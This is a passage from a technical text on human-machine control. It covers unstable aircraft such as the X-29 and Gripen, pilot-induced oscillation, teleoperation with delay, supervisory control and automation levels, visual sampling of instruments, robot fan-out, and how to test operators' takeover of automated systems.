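|---|---|---|---|
| Landing approach, Mach 0.26 at 4,000 ft | 1.5 per s | 0.46 s | 49° |
| Mach 0.70 at 20,000 ft | 2.9 per s | 0.24 s | 45° |
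| Mach 0.90 at 8,000 ft | 5.1 per s | 0.14 s | 35° |

By the rough limit above, a pilot might be able to control the first by hand but would lose control of the third. The lag of the control surfaces would make all three harder to control.

The automatic system sent the surfaces up to 40 commands a second, according to NASA (2021). (Stein gives 80, but Grauer explains that the computer alternated between pitch and the other axes.) At a λ of 6, an error grows by 16 per cent between commands. It would more than triple during a pilot's 0.2-second delay.

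Even this loop was only just good enough, because of a limit that applies to people and computers alike. Bode's integral exactly quantifies the trade-off seen earlier in the human loop, between reducing slow disturbances and amplifying faster ones. If S is the error with feedback divided by the error without it, the area under the logarithm of |S| over all frequencies is zero for a stable machine and πλ for one with a single unstable mode. By this measure, feedback around an unstable machine must amplify disturbances more than it reduces them.

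The amplification has to fit within the available bandwidth, Ω, the range over which the hardware responds as designed. If the loop must also perform well up to a frequency Ω1, the lowest possible peak of |S| is

exp[(πλ + Ω1)/Ω]

For the X-29, Stein used a λ of 6, an Ω1 of 3 and an available bandwidth Ω of 40 radians per second, which gives a peak of about 1.7. He could get a phase margin of at most 35 degrees, while the military standard required 45. Design teams argued for years about who was at fault before they accepted that no controller could do better, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12, the formula gives a peak of about 6, so a small error in the pilot's response would be enough to lose control.

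Grauer confirms that 40 was a reasonable figure but disputes the reason for it. Stein attributed the limit to the bending of the fuselage and the computer's update rate, while Grauer attributes it to both the hydraulic actuators and the control law. Grauer also finds the formula too imprecise to set margins in a real design. It is most useful early in a project, as a warning that the requirements may be impossible to meet.

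The computers also had to keep working, since a pilot could not take over from them in the worst flight conditions. Stein estimates that even the best electronic equipment fails once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. With three channels and a majority vote, the system survives one failure. If each channel failed once per 1,000 hours, two of the three would fail during the same one-hour flight about once in 330,000 flights.

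This figure assumes that the channels fail independently, but a programming mistake affects every computer that runs the same program. The X-29 had three digital computers, and according to NASA, if one failed, the other two took over. To guard against shared programming mistakes, each computer also had an analog backup with a much simpler control law. The A320 instead used four channels with two makes of processor and software from different teams.

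### Inner loops, outer loops and authority

Once the fast loop is automated, the pilot can control a slower loop around it. The pilot watches the flight path, decides that the nose should rise, and commands a pitch rate, and the computer makes the many small surface movements that produce it. This works only if the inner loop is much faster than the outer one. An inner loop that behaves like a simple lag reduces the pilot's phase margin by 11 degrees if its bandwidth is five times the pilot's crossover frequency, and by 45 degrees if the two are equal.

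The pilot no longer chooses the position of the control surfaces from moment to moment. According to Grauer's models, the X-29's stick commanded a pitch rate on the landing approach but a vertical acceleration in faster flight. Engineers had decided in advance what the same stick movement would do in each mode. A pilot's authority over such an aircraft depends on who sets the inner loop's goals, who can switch its mode and who fixes the largest command it will accept. A pilot who can only change a goal within fixed limits has less authority than the continuous movement of the stick suggests.

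### Handling-quality ratings

Such a system can be hard to fly even when each of its parts meets its specification. Engineers therefore ask test pilots to fly a defined task, such as holding formation within a stated distance, and then rate the aircraft from 1 to 10 on the Cooper-Harper scale.

The pilot reaches the rating by answering a series of questions. An uncontrollable aircraft is rated 10. If the aircraft is controllable but the pilot cannot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, the rating is 7 to 9. If performance is adequate but the aircraft needs improvement, the rating is 4 to 6. A satisfactory aircraft is rated 1 to 3, which corresponds roughly to Level 1 in aircraft specifications.

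A rating covers the display, stick, control law and aircraft together, but it applies only to the task the pilot flew and to how tightly the pilot had to control the aircraft. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes how this limitation misled a team testing a backup control system on an F-14 fighter. The backup cut the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The team knew this was risky, so the pilot approached a refuelling tanker in small steps. The handling was solidly Level 1 to within about 5 feet of the refuelling basket.

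When the probe touched the basket, the aircraft began to pitch violently. It was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees before the probe came free. Recordings from a later, similar event showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled just before contact. The pilot had been flying formation on the tanker's fuselage until the last few feet, then switched to aiming at the basket, which required precision of inches instead of feet.

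### Pilot-induced oscillation

The F-14 events were pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections arrive so late that they keep the aircraft oscillating. The National Research Council gives typical frequencies of 2 to 5 radians per second when the pilot responds to the error, and 4 to 10 when the pilot synchronizes with the oscillation. Letting go of the stick often stops the oscillation if the aircraft and its inner loop are stable, but a pilot close to the ground or another aircraft may be unable to let go.

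Some oscillations disappear with practice. In 7 of the 15 incidents during tests of the Saab J-35 fighter in 1960, the pilot was flying the type for the first time. Other oscillations come from the design, and training does not remove them. The National Research Council stresses that these oscillations do not imply poor airmanship. It adds that ordinary line pilots are not trained to recognize them and so may not report them.

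A computer that makes an aircraft easier to fly can also add delay, which can make the aircraft oscillate. An extra 0.1 seconds for sampling, filtering and computing would cut the phase margin of the 1965 integrator loop from 41 degrees to 14, and 0.15 seconds would leave none. The person could restore the margin after the 0.1-second delay by responding less strongly, lowering the crossover frequency from 4.75 to about 3 radians per second. A pilot may therefore not notice the added delay until an urgent task makes them respond more strongly.

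Actuator rate limits are more treacherous because the delay they add depends on how far the pilot moves the stick. To swing A degrees either way at a frequency of ω radians per second, a control surface needs a top speed of A·ω degrees per second. The F-14's tail could normally follow swings of 10 degrees either way at up to 3.5 radians per second, but only up to 1 radian per second with the backup system.

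When a command swings much too fast for the surface, the surface moves at full speed in one direction until it meets the command, and then reverses. Its movement becomes a triangular wave that lags the command by

arccos[(π/2)·R/(A·ω)]

where R is the surface's top speed. (The formula applies once the command needs about 1.9 times that speed.) A command that needs twice the available speed suffers a lag of 38 degrees, and one that needs four times the speed suffers 67. Suppose the F-14 pilot's commands had only just stayed within the limit during the approach. Tripling them would have added 58 degrees of lag, enough to use up the whole margin of the integrator loop above. The larger swings that follow provoke larger corrections, which add still more lag.

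This explains why an aircraft can fly well until a sudden loss of control, which test pilots call a cliff. The National Research Council reports that control surfaces were rate-limited in most of the severe oscillations for which flight recordings exist. Neither small test inputs nor a linear model will reveal the cliff in advance.

The danger is greater in an unstable aircraft because the surfaces that carry out the pilot's commands also keep the aircraft stable. For the unstable element dm/dt = λ·m + K·u, with u limited to a maximum of U, no controller can recover once m exceeds K·U/λ. Stein simulated the X-29 with rate limits and found that it responded normally to small commands but diverged when a command was only slightly larger than the largest safe one.

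### The Gripen accidents

The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen was the first fighter in which these problems became widely visible. Stein puts its divergence rate at about half that of the X-29, which would make the Gripen's rate around 3 per second. At that rate an error grows 20-fold in a second. *Positivt innehåll* (1994), an article in the Swedish air force's magazine FV-Nytt about a parliamentary inquiry, likewise reports that the aircraft could become uncontrollable within about a second if nothing corrected its pitch.

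A prototype crashed on landing on 2 February 1989, and the pilot survived. A second Gripen crashed during an air show in Stockholm on 8 August 1993, the date recorded by the Aviation Safety Network. Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash* gives the sequence:

1. The pilot, Lars Rådeström, was completing a full turn at 154 knots (285 km/h), about 280 metres up.
2. The nose suddenly dropped.
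3. He tried to correct, but the aircraft did not respond properly.
4. It rolled through 20 degrees, pitched up and stalled.
5. He ejected, and the empty aircraft seemed to steady itself before it hit the ground.

The last step suggests that the automatic loop could still stabilize the aircraft once the pilot's commands stopped, although a brief recovery seen from the ground is weak evidence. FlightGlobal attributes both losses to pilot-induced oscillations. Extreme stick movements could saturate the computers, and this saturation and the limited speed of the control surfaces delayed the aircraft's response.

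Earlier tests had shown that extreme inputs could cause a loss of control. The inquiry found that before the first crash, the Swedish defence procurement agency had warned in increasingly sharp terms of serious problems with the control system, though it still expected the aircraft to meet its specification. The inquiry also found signs that the project had considered the pilot's role late and given it relatively little attention.

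### Limits that refuse a command

Saab's new software contained 11 filters covering pitch, roll and yaw. When the control surfaces approached their top speed, the filters reduced the pilot's commands, which removed the added lag when the pilot quickly reversed the stick. The pilot could still move the stick all the way, but the aircraft would not carry out the full command.

An envelope limit works on the same principle but keeps the aircraft's state within safe bounds. To prevent a stall, for example, a designer might program the computer to cap the nose-up rate, in degrees per second, at twice the number of degrees left before the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) reaches its limit. If the limit is 25 degrees, the pilot can command up to 10 degrees per second at an angle of 20 degrees, 2 degrees per second at 24, and no further nose-up rotation at 25.

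Such limits let a frightened pilot pull the stick fully back and get the aircraft's maximum safe performance without having to judge the margin. The inquiry reported by FV-Nytt pointed to this use of the Gripen's computers, and noted that newer control systems were designed to tolerate some careless handling in stressful combat. Limits also protect against cliffs, which pilots have little chance to learn about safely.

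One objection is that the designer cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot about to hit a mountain might reasonably risk a stall or overstress the wings. Limits also reduce performance. Stein points out that a control law redesigned to avoid rate limits will respond less well, especially on an unstable aircraft. And limits depend on accurate measurements. If an angle-of-attack sensor wrongly reads 25 degrees, the system in the example would block a nose-up command that the pilot urgently needs.

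The case for letting a machine block a command is strongest when the machine could not have carried it out anyway. A control surface already moving at its top speed cannot go faster, so the Gripen's filters took away little that the pilot could have used. The case is weaker when the limit protects a margin that the pilot may have good reason to use, or when one faulty sensor can trigger the limit. An override helps in those cases, but it also lets a panicking pilot exceed the limit when its protection is needed.

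### Limiting the automation instead

The same method can restrict what the computer does to the pilot. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system had a fixed share of control and repeatedly intervened because of faulty sensor data, with catastrophic results. Many newer schemes adjust the computer's share according to the pilot's workload, but Uzun and Yildiz point out that bad assistance can change the workload too, so the scheme may adapt to the harm instead of counteracting it.

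They add the pilot's command and the automatic assistance together, and run a second simulation alongside in which the same pilot flies without assistance. If e is the difference between the actual state and this baseline, the assistance must keep

eᵀ·W·e ≤ η²

where W weights the different parts of the state and η sets how far the automation may pull the aircraft away. The filter also keeps the pilot's workload, which they define as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change, within bounds calculated from the baseline. At each moment it chooses the assistance closest to what the automation proposed that satisfies all these limits. Zero assistance always satisfies them, so the filter can always disengage the automation.

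In simulations of an F-16 holding a pitch angle, the filter kept the workload limits from drifting under four severe kinds of unsafe assistance. The simulated pilot was a linear model with fixed settings. The guarantee depends on that model matching the real pilot, who might respond quite differently once the aircraft starts to behave abnormally.

Disengaging the assistance is safe here only because the feedback that stabilizes the aircraft stays on. Uzun and Yildiz count this feedback as part of the machine, and their filter can remove only the assistance added on top of it. They also assume that the pilot can fly the stabilized aircraft without help. If a switch turned off all the automation on an X-29 at Mach 0.9, no pilot could control the aircraft, even with full authority over it.

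## How to supervise processes too fast or too many to steer by hand

Stability augmentation lets a pilot leave the fast corrections to a computer and steer a slower loop, but the pilot still has to see the result of each command soon after giving it. This is impossible over long distances. An operator on Earth steering a robot arm on the Moon sees it respond about 2.6 seconds late, because radio signals take that long to make the round trip. If the operator's own delay adds another 0.2 seconds, continuous feedback barely reduces disturbances with periods shorter than about 28 seconds.

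### Moving and waiting

People cope with long delays by moving in steps instead of steering continuously. They move the arm part of the way, stop, wait until the screen shows where it ended up, and then make the next move. Engineers call this strategy move-and-wait. Each correction responds to an up-to-date error, so the growing oscillations of a delayed loop cannot start.

William Ferrell studied the problem at MIT, under the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in his doctoral thesis *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964). In one of their experiments, people used a manipulator that moved in two directions to grasp a small block, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. People could still work accurately but took longer, and their performance without a delay was enough to predict how much longer. If a task takes T0 seconds without a delay and the person has to stop N times to see the result,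 the time with a delay of td is roughly

T = T0 + N·(tr + td)

where tr is the reaction time, about 0.2 seconds.

The prediction works because N, the number of moves, depends mainly on the precision of the task and very little on the delay. Suppose each move misses by a tenth of the distance. An operator who starts a metre from a bolt is 100 millimetres away after one move, 10 after two and 1 after three. Getting that close would still take three moves if the delay were an hour instead of a second. Fine positioning needs more corrections than carrying an object across open space, so delay slows it more.

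A task that takes one minute without a delay would take about two minutes on the Moon if the operator on Earth had to wait 20 times for a signal to make the round trip. Ferrell and Sheridan, writing in IEEE Spectrum (1967), thought the Moon's delay might be tolerable but not that of Mars, which they put at 188 seconds or more. Their figure is close to the one-way signal time when Mars is nearest. The round trip takes twice as long, so the same task on Mars would take just over two hours.

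Move-and-wait also requires that the operator can choose when to respond. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan warns against control sticks that continuously push back with delayed forces from the remote arm. The delayed push moves the operator's hand, which sends a new command, and the loop can become unstable even though the operator meant to wait.

### Sending goals instead of movements

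Engineers can't shorten the signal delay to Mars, but they can reduce the number of times the operator has to wait for it. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer beside the remote arm, an arrangement they called supervisory control. The operator sends a goal, such as picking up a block, and the computer uses the arm's sensors to make corrections on the spot. If two such commands replace the 20 moves, the Mars task takes less than 14 minutes.

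Supervisory control has a fast loop at the remote site and a slow one through the person, who sets goals and checks results. Ferrell and Sheridan added a third loop between the person and a local computer that simulates the remote arm, much as a predictor display does.

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, describe SUPERMAN, a system in which the person handles the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine handles the well-defined ones. To remove a nut, the operator placed the gripper on it and started a stored program. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the arm met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program repeated the cycle; otherwise it returned control to the operator. A local loop like this can help even without a delay because, as Sheridan notes, an arm may have to react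 faster than a person can to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

Early tests were encouraging but mixed. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) had people move a simulated block from one hole to another, either by hand or with programs that grasped and lifted the block, searched for the hole, or lowered and released the block. The programs had some advantages when the task was hard to do by hand, but they reduced the strain of watching more than the time taken, and people needed more training to use them. Ferrell and Sheridan add that people did worse on the part they still had to do by hand. The operators seem to have used the programs to make the task easier rather than to improve their scores. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of a later system, reports that operators completed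 tasks faster than with manual control and preferred the system.

### What the supervisor does

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result.

Planning means choosing a goal, dividing it into steps the machine can manage, and considering what might go wrong. Sheridan suggests trying commands on a simulated arm until the result looks right, then sending them to the real one.

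The steps also have to be the right size for the person giving the instructions. Ferrell and Sheridan point out that people find steps hard to express if they are too small, because people normally make such movements without thinking. Pointing at an object is also easier than typing its coordinates, so Ferrell and Sheridan combined typed commands with movements of a model arm. An operator could in principle type "get" and indicate the object by hand.

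While the machine works, the supervisor monitors it. An "OK" message may be enough when all goes well, but a supervisor who has to diagnose a failure needs far more detail, so the designer has to provide a display for that rare case. McCandlish noticed that people wanted to see the picture while a program was running, just to reassure themselves that it was doing what they had intended. They asked for it often when the programs contained faults.

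To intervene, the supervisor can change the goal, stop the machine or steer by hand. In SUPERMAN, pulling on the control arm was enough to take over. But the program had by then moved the remote arm, so the system had to realign the two arms before manual control could resume. The supervisor's understanding of the situation may also be out of date.

Learning takes place between tasks, when the supervisor works out which programs succeed under which conditions, and corrects or saves them for later use.

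### Levels of automation

A supervisor can delegate a little or almost everything. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale of ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

1. The person makes all the decisions.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer also recommends one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer chooses an action, and the person decides whether to take it.
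5. The computer carries out its choice if the person approves.
6. The computer carries out its choice unless the person stops it in time.
7. The computer acts and then reports what it did.
8. The computer acts and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether to report.
10. The computer's program determines both whether to act and whether to report.

For a fast process, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6, because the process waits indefinitely for the person at level 5 but not at level 6. If the supervisor needs eight seconds to understand a proposed action and the computer acts after three, level 6 works like level 7. The level number doesn't show this because it doesn't specify either time.

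Engineers still find it convenient to describe robot control along a single dimension. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) describes a spectrum from direct control, in which the user steers the robot without automated help, to supervisory control, in which the user gives commands and receives feedback at a very high level.

The main criticism of a single scale is that it hides which function the person has delegated. Suppose a control-room computer reduces 1,000 alarms to three and leaves the decision to the operator. The operator cannot respond to an alarm that the filter removed, even though the system looks like level 2, with the person firmly in charge. With the nut-removing arm, the person chooses the action and the machine carries it out. Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens later proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action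 and carrying it out. Four ratings are less convenient than one, but they distinguish the alarm system, which automates analysis, from the arm, which automates execution.

### How often a supervisor has to look

A person can read only one of several widely spaced instruments at a time, so engineers can treat monitoring as sampling. The rule of two samples per cycle, which also limits intermittent control, then determines how often the person must look. The American psychologist John Senders used it to predict that a person must look at a dial 2W times per second to follow all of its movement, where W is the dial's bandwidth in cycles per second.

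Each look also takes time, and a more precise reading takes longer. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), the share of a person's time that an instrument requires is

2W·[K·log₂(A/E) + C]

Here A is the typical size of the needle's swings, E is the error the person can accept, K is the time to take in one bit, and C is the time to move the eyes and settle on the dial. Adding up the shares shows whether one person can watch the whole panel.

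Suppose K is 0.1 seconds, C is 0.2 seconds and A is four times E, so each look takes 0.4 seconds. Four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cycles per second together need 2.4 looks per second, which takes 96 per cent of the person's time. If the acceptable error halves, each look takes 0.5 seconds and the total rises to 120 per cent, so one person can't monitor all four dials that accurately.

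Even a workload of 96 per cent is too much in practice, because two dials may need checking at once and one must wait. Senders and colleagues therefore proposed treating the dials as a queue. If dials need checking at random times, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 0.2 seconds when they take up half the person's time, but 4.8 seconds when they take up 96 per cent.

Senders tested the sampling rule with these four bandwidths. Five students watched the dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a threshold. They glanced at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, close to the predicted 2W (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, 2018). But when five other students watched six dials, the glance rate increased much less with bandwidth, following 0.18 + 0.61W.

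Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial test with 86 students and an eye tracker, and found nearly the same flat line. Taken at face value, it means that people looked at the fastest dial only about half as often as they should. But part of the shortfall comes from the counting, because two looks in a row at the same dial count as one glance. Senders and colleagues give a correction for this, which assumes that each look falls on a dial at random, in proportion to how often that dial needs one:

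| Bandwidth, cycles per second | Looks needed per second, 2W | Glances expected per second after correction | Glances per second, fitted line for the last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

With the correction, people glanced at the fast dials almost as often as the theory predicts, and at the slowest one more than three times as often. The theory also implies longer glances at the faster dials, since repeated looks merge, and the eye tracker confirmed this. (The same correction would make the four-dial result too steep, unless the published rates already allowed for repeats.)

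Although the students looked at the dials at roughly the predicted rate, they pressed the key within half a second of only 48 per cent of the crossings in the first session and 51 per cent in the last. They caught more crossings when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel (53 per cent) than when those dials were mostly at the corners (48 per cent).

The students also varied the time between looks. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its needle was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. This is sensible because a supervisor usually needs to know only whether a value stays within limits, not to reconstruct its whole movement. Senders and colleagues calculate when to look next from the last reading and how quickly readings go out of date.

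Suppose a value's correlation with its earlier readings decays with a time constant of ten seconds, and its limit is two standard deviations above its average. The supervisor wants to look again before the chance of finding the value over the limit exceeds 1 per cent. The next look is due 6.7 seconds after an average reading, but only 1.3 seconds after a reading halfway from the average to the limit.

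People can also notice a fast-moving needle out of the corner of their eye, so they don't have to rely on their memory of each dial. *Expectancy or Salience*, a later dial-monitoring study, concludes that both a dial's bandwidth and how much it stands out guide attention, and recommends making critical elements conspicuous.

### How many robots one person can supervise

A robot that can work alone for a while is like an instrument that needs only an occasional look, except that the operator must spend longer on it each time. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich compare neglect to a transmission delay, because an operator who turns from robot A to robot B voluntarily adds a delay to A's control loop.

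A simple sketch relates a robot's effectiveness to the time since an operator last attended to it. A directly steered robot can be very effective but fails almost at once when the operator turns away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective, but its effectiveness stays constant without attention. A robot that follows a list of waypoints lies between the two. The neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable level, and the interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore it.

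Crandall and Goodrich built a system in which the operator could switch each robot between three modes with different levels of autonomy. In one mode the operator suggested a direction with a joystick, and in another with markers on a map. In the third the suggested direction was always straight ahead, so the robot wandered by itself. In every mode the robot continually combined the suggestion with readings from seven of its sonar sensors. Obstacles within 40 inches counted against a direction, and clear space beyond 65 inches counted in its favour. A separate check blocked any movement that would take the robot out of the space its sensors showed to be clear. The system shows that one control program can serve several levels of autonomy, but not how many robots a person can handle. Crandall and Goodrich had the impression that the assisted joystick reduced workload, but they left that for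 later testing.

A simple formula estimates that number, which engineers call the fan-out. While one robot works alone for its neglect time, NT, the operator can attend to others for an interaction time, IT, each:

fan-out = 1 + NT/IT

With a neglect time of 50 seconds and an interaction time of 10, one person could supervise six robots.

This is optimistic because it allows no time for switching. If the operator needs five seconds to find the next robot on the screen and understand its situation, each visit takes 15 seconds, and the fan-out becomes

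(NT + IT) / (IT + switching time) = 60/15 = 4

Even four is possible only if the robots need help at regular intervals. If several need help together, some have to wait. The next table assumes that the times vary at random, with an average of 50 seconds alone and 15 seconds per visit (an exponential distribution for both), and that a robot stops safely until the operator comes:

| Robots | Average wait for the operator | Average number working alone |
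|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 s | 1.5 |
| 4 | 14 s | 2.5 |
| 6 | 32 s | 3.1 |
| 8 | 57 s | 3.3 |

Doubling the team from four robots to eight adds less than one robot's worth of work and quadruples the average wait. A warehouse robot can stand still for a minute with little harm, but an aircraft that needs a new course can't wait that long, so the longest acceptable wait may limit the team's size before the operator's total time does.

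The switching time is unlikely to stay at five seconds either, because in a larger team more happens to each robot between visits and the operator has more to catch up on. The frequency of visits also limits what the operator can correct. Someone who visits each of four robots once a minute cannot follow changes with periods shorter than two minutes, so the robots' own control loops must handle anything faster.

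The calculation also assumes that the robots run into trouble independently. A storm, a lost radio link or a fault in shared software can stop all of them at once, and the last of four robots would then wait 45 seconds for the operator even if each visit took the usual 15. An estimate of fan-out from ordinary operation does not cover this case, so a test of the system should include it.

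## How to test whether a supervisor can take back control

Unlike a stopped robot, a car keeps moving while its supervisor takes over. If automatic steering fails on a straight road and the car drifts sideways at 0.2 metres per second, starting 0.8 metres from the lane marking, the driver has four seconds before the car reaches the marking. A driver who grips the wheel after three seconds has responded to the alarm in time, but the car will still cross the marking if the driver takes another two seconds to steer the right way.

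Taking over has five stages, and a person can fail at any of them:

| Stage | What the person has to do | What a test can record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Realize that something has changed | Time from the fault to a report or a changed response |
| Identifying | Work out what has changed | Whether the person's account fits the fault |
| Choosing | Decide whether to steer, stop the machine or leave it alone | Whether the choice suited the fault |
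| Acting | Make a correction that helps | Time of the first useful control movement |
| Settling | Adapt to the machine as it now behaves | Time until the error returns to its normal range and stays there |

An alarm-response time usually runs from the alarm to when the person touches the controls. It leaves out any delay before the alarm and everything after the touch, so a wrong movement counts as a success. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites three driving studies that found reaction time alone is not enough to judge the quality of a takeover. Many researchers still measure little else. *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assessed 107 papers in full and excluded 21 because they had no objective measure of takeover quality.

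### When the machine changes without warning

Researchers study the later stages by changing the controlled element in the middle of a tracking run. *Adaptive Manual Control* (Van Ham, 2021) describes a 1964 experiment in which Young and colleagues suddenly changed the size or direction of a pure gain. When the gain rose, people overshot but brought the error back to normal within one or two seconds. When the stick's direction reversed, their corrections increased the error for about half a second before they reversed their response. When both changed at once, people adjusted to the new direction first and the new gain afterwards. These results come from only two people, who knew that changes would occur.

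Fast responses can also be wrong. In recordings that Weir and Phatak analysed in 1967, some people reversed their stick movements even though the machine's direction had not changed. The suggested explanation is that they reversed as a precaution, because missing a real reversal would have had serious consequences.

Full adaptation usually takes two to five seconds, depending on the change, according to Van Ham, Pool and Mulder's *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (2022). It can take longer, and McRuer and Krendel reported oscillations lasting 6 to 20 seconds after a pure gain became a double integrator.

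In an experiment at Delft, six students with tracking experience controlled a system that behaved much like an integrator. Between 33 and 45 seconds into each run, it changed to behave much like a double integrator. The students had to track as accurately as possible and press a trigger on the stick when they noticed the change. Over 96 runs, the median press came 6.6 seconds after the change. Three presses came before the change, and in one run the student never noticed it. Every run contained the same kind of change and the students had practised detecting it, so a supervisor who expects nothing to happen will probably take longer.

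A theory from the 1960s holds that people notice a change when the error, or the speed at which it is changing, leaves the range they have learned to expect. Its original limit was twice the highest error speed seen before the change. That limit would have missed 93 per cent of the changes in the Delft experiment. To find a better one, van Ham and colleagues looked for the most unusual peak shortly before each button press. Most of these peaks were between two and six times the normal standard deviation. A limit of 3.9 standard deviations matched the students best:

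| Time of detection | Students | Limit of 3.9 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.2 s after the change, or before it | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| 2.2 to 7.4 s after | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| Later | 42.7% | 32.3% |
| Never | 1.0% | 11.5% |

The match is a fit and not a prediction, because the researchers chose the limit using the same runs. It still helps explain why detection is slow. If normal errors follow a bell curve, the measured standard deviations imply that, with nothing wrong, the error alone would pass a limit of two standard deviations about every 12 seconds. It would pass three about every 2.4 minutes, and 3.9 about every 54 minutes. Even at the highest limit, someone watching for an eight-hour shift would get about nine false alarms. Raising the limit further would reduce false alarms, but real faults would take longer to notice.

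### Adapting without noticing

The students often adapted their control before they pressed the button. Van Ham estimated how strongly they responded to the speed of the error, which they must do to control a double integrator. This response reached its new level an average of 7.2 seconds after the change in runs where they pressed within 7.4 seconds, and 7.9 seconds after it in runs where they pressed later. Some of those later presses came more than 40 seconds after the change.

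The estimates are rough because they relate stick and error signals without using the forcing function, which can bias them. Some students may also have noticed the change but delayed pressing the button because it was on the stick they were steering with. Still, a button press and a change in steering measure different things. A person who has adapted without noticing may keep the machine steady but has no reason to warn anyone or stop it.

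People's ratings after the event can also be an unreliable measure of whether they noticed a change. In an experiment with simulated aircraft, Lu (2018), in *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries using a cybernetic approach*, found such ratings so inaccurate and inconsistent that he used tracking performance and control behaviour instead. In his simulations, these measures were most sensitive to changes in the aircraft's response at about 3 radians per second, near the crossover frequency. A fault that mainly alters the response at much lower or higher frequencies can therefore be larger before it affects tracking.

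### Faults that leave the result unchanged

A change to an easier machine may give no warning. Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations*, fitted a model to tracking data from ten people. The model adapts when a smoothed measure of error reaches three times its usual size. When the machine changed from an integrator to a double integrator, the researchers could adjust the model to adapt for five of the seven people they tested it on. When the machine changed from a double integrator to an integrator, which is easier to control, the model never adapted for anyone.

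A person used to controlling a double integrator supplies lead, and this response still works well enough if the machine starts to behave like an integrator. The error does not grow, so the person has no reason to look for a cause. This result comes from a model of the human operator, and real people might notice that the stick feels different. If they don't, they keep a wrong internal model of the machine, which may matter during the next large manoeuvre or after a second fault.

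How easily a fault can be detected also depends on when it occurs. Jakimovska and colleagues simulated the harder change at 1,000 different moments. The model detected it in 53 per cent of cases with one target signal and 74 per cent with another, mostly when the target was moving quickly.

Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can similarly camouflage a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Suppose a tank springs a leak that grows by one litre per second every minute, and the controller can add up to ten litres per second to hold the level. The level stays constant for ten minutes and then starts to fall, with the controller already at its limit. An operator watching the level sees no sign of the leak until then, but the inlet valve's movement would have revealed it within minutes. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems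 monitor for such unusual movements and that they fail obviously.

### Why better automation can make takeover harder

Bainbridge argues more broadly that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks are often rare and difficult, and automation has removed the routine work that would have prepared the operator for them.

Manual skill fades without use, especially the feel for when and how far to move a control. An operator who takes over after months of monitoring may set the process oscillating, and then cannot tell whether the oscillation comes from the fault or from their own corrections. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take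 over in seconds has no time to do this.

Lack of practice could cancel the benefit of more reliable automation. For example, an operator who works 1,600 hours a year with a system that hands over control every 100 hours gets 16 takeovers a year. If handovers become ten times rarer, the operator gets fewer than two. If the share of failed takeovers then rises from 2 to 20 per cent because the operator is out of practice, the number of failures per year stays the same.

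Bainbridge argued from process plants and flight decks, and did not measure how fast skills decay. Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) tested a related point in *Design of Automation for Telerobots and the Effect on Performance*. People supervised a simulated robot that handled nuclear materials at various levels of automation, and had to detect and correct problems when the automation failed. With more automation, normal performance improved and people reported less workload, but they responded to failures more slowly and handled them worse. They handled failures best after working at lower, intermediate levels of automation. These differences appeared within an experiment, so long-term loss of skill cannot explain them, and being out of the loop seems to be enough to impair people's response to failures.

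### What alerts, practice, engagement and warning can do

There is good evidence that alerts can help drivers take back control sooner. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual alert or none. But an alert helps only with faults that the system can detect, and it mainly shortens the time drivers take to notice them. Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working, and warned that too many flashing lights confuse people.

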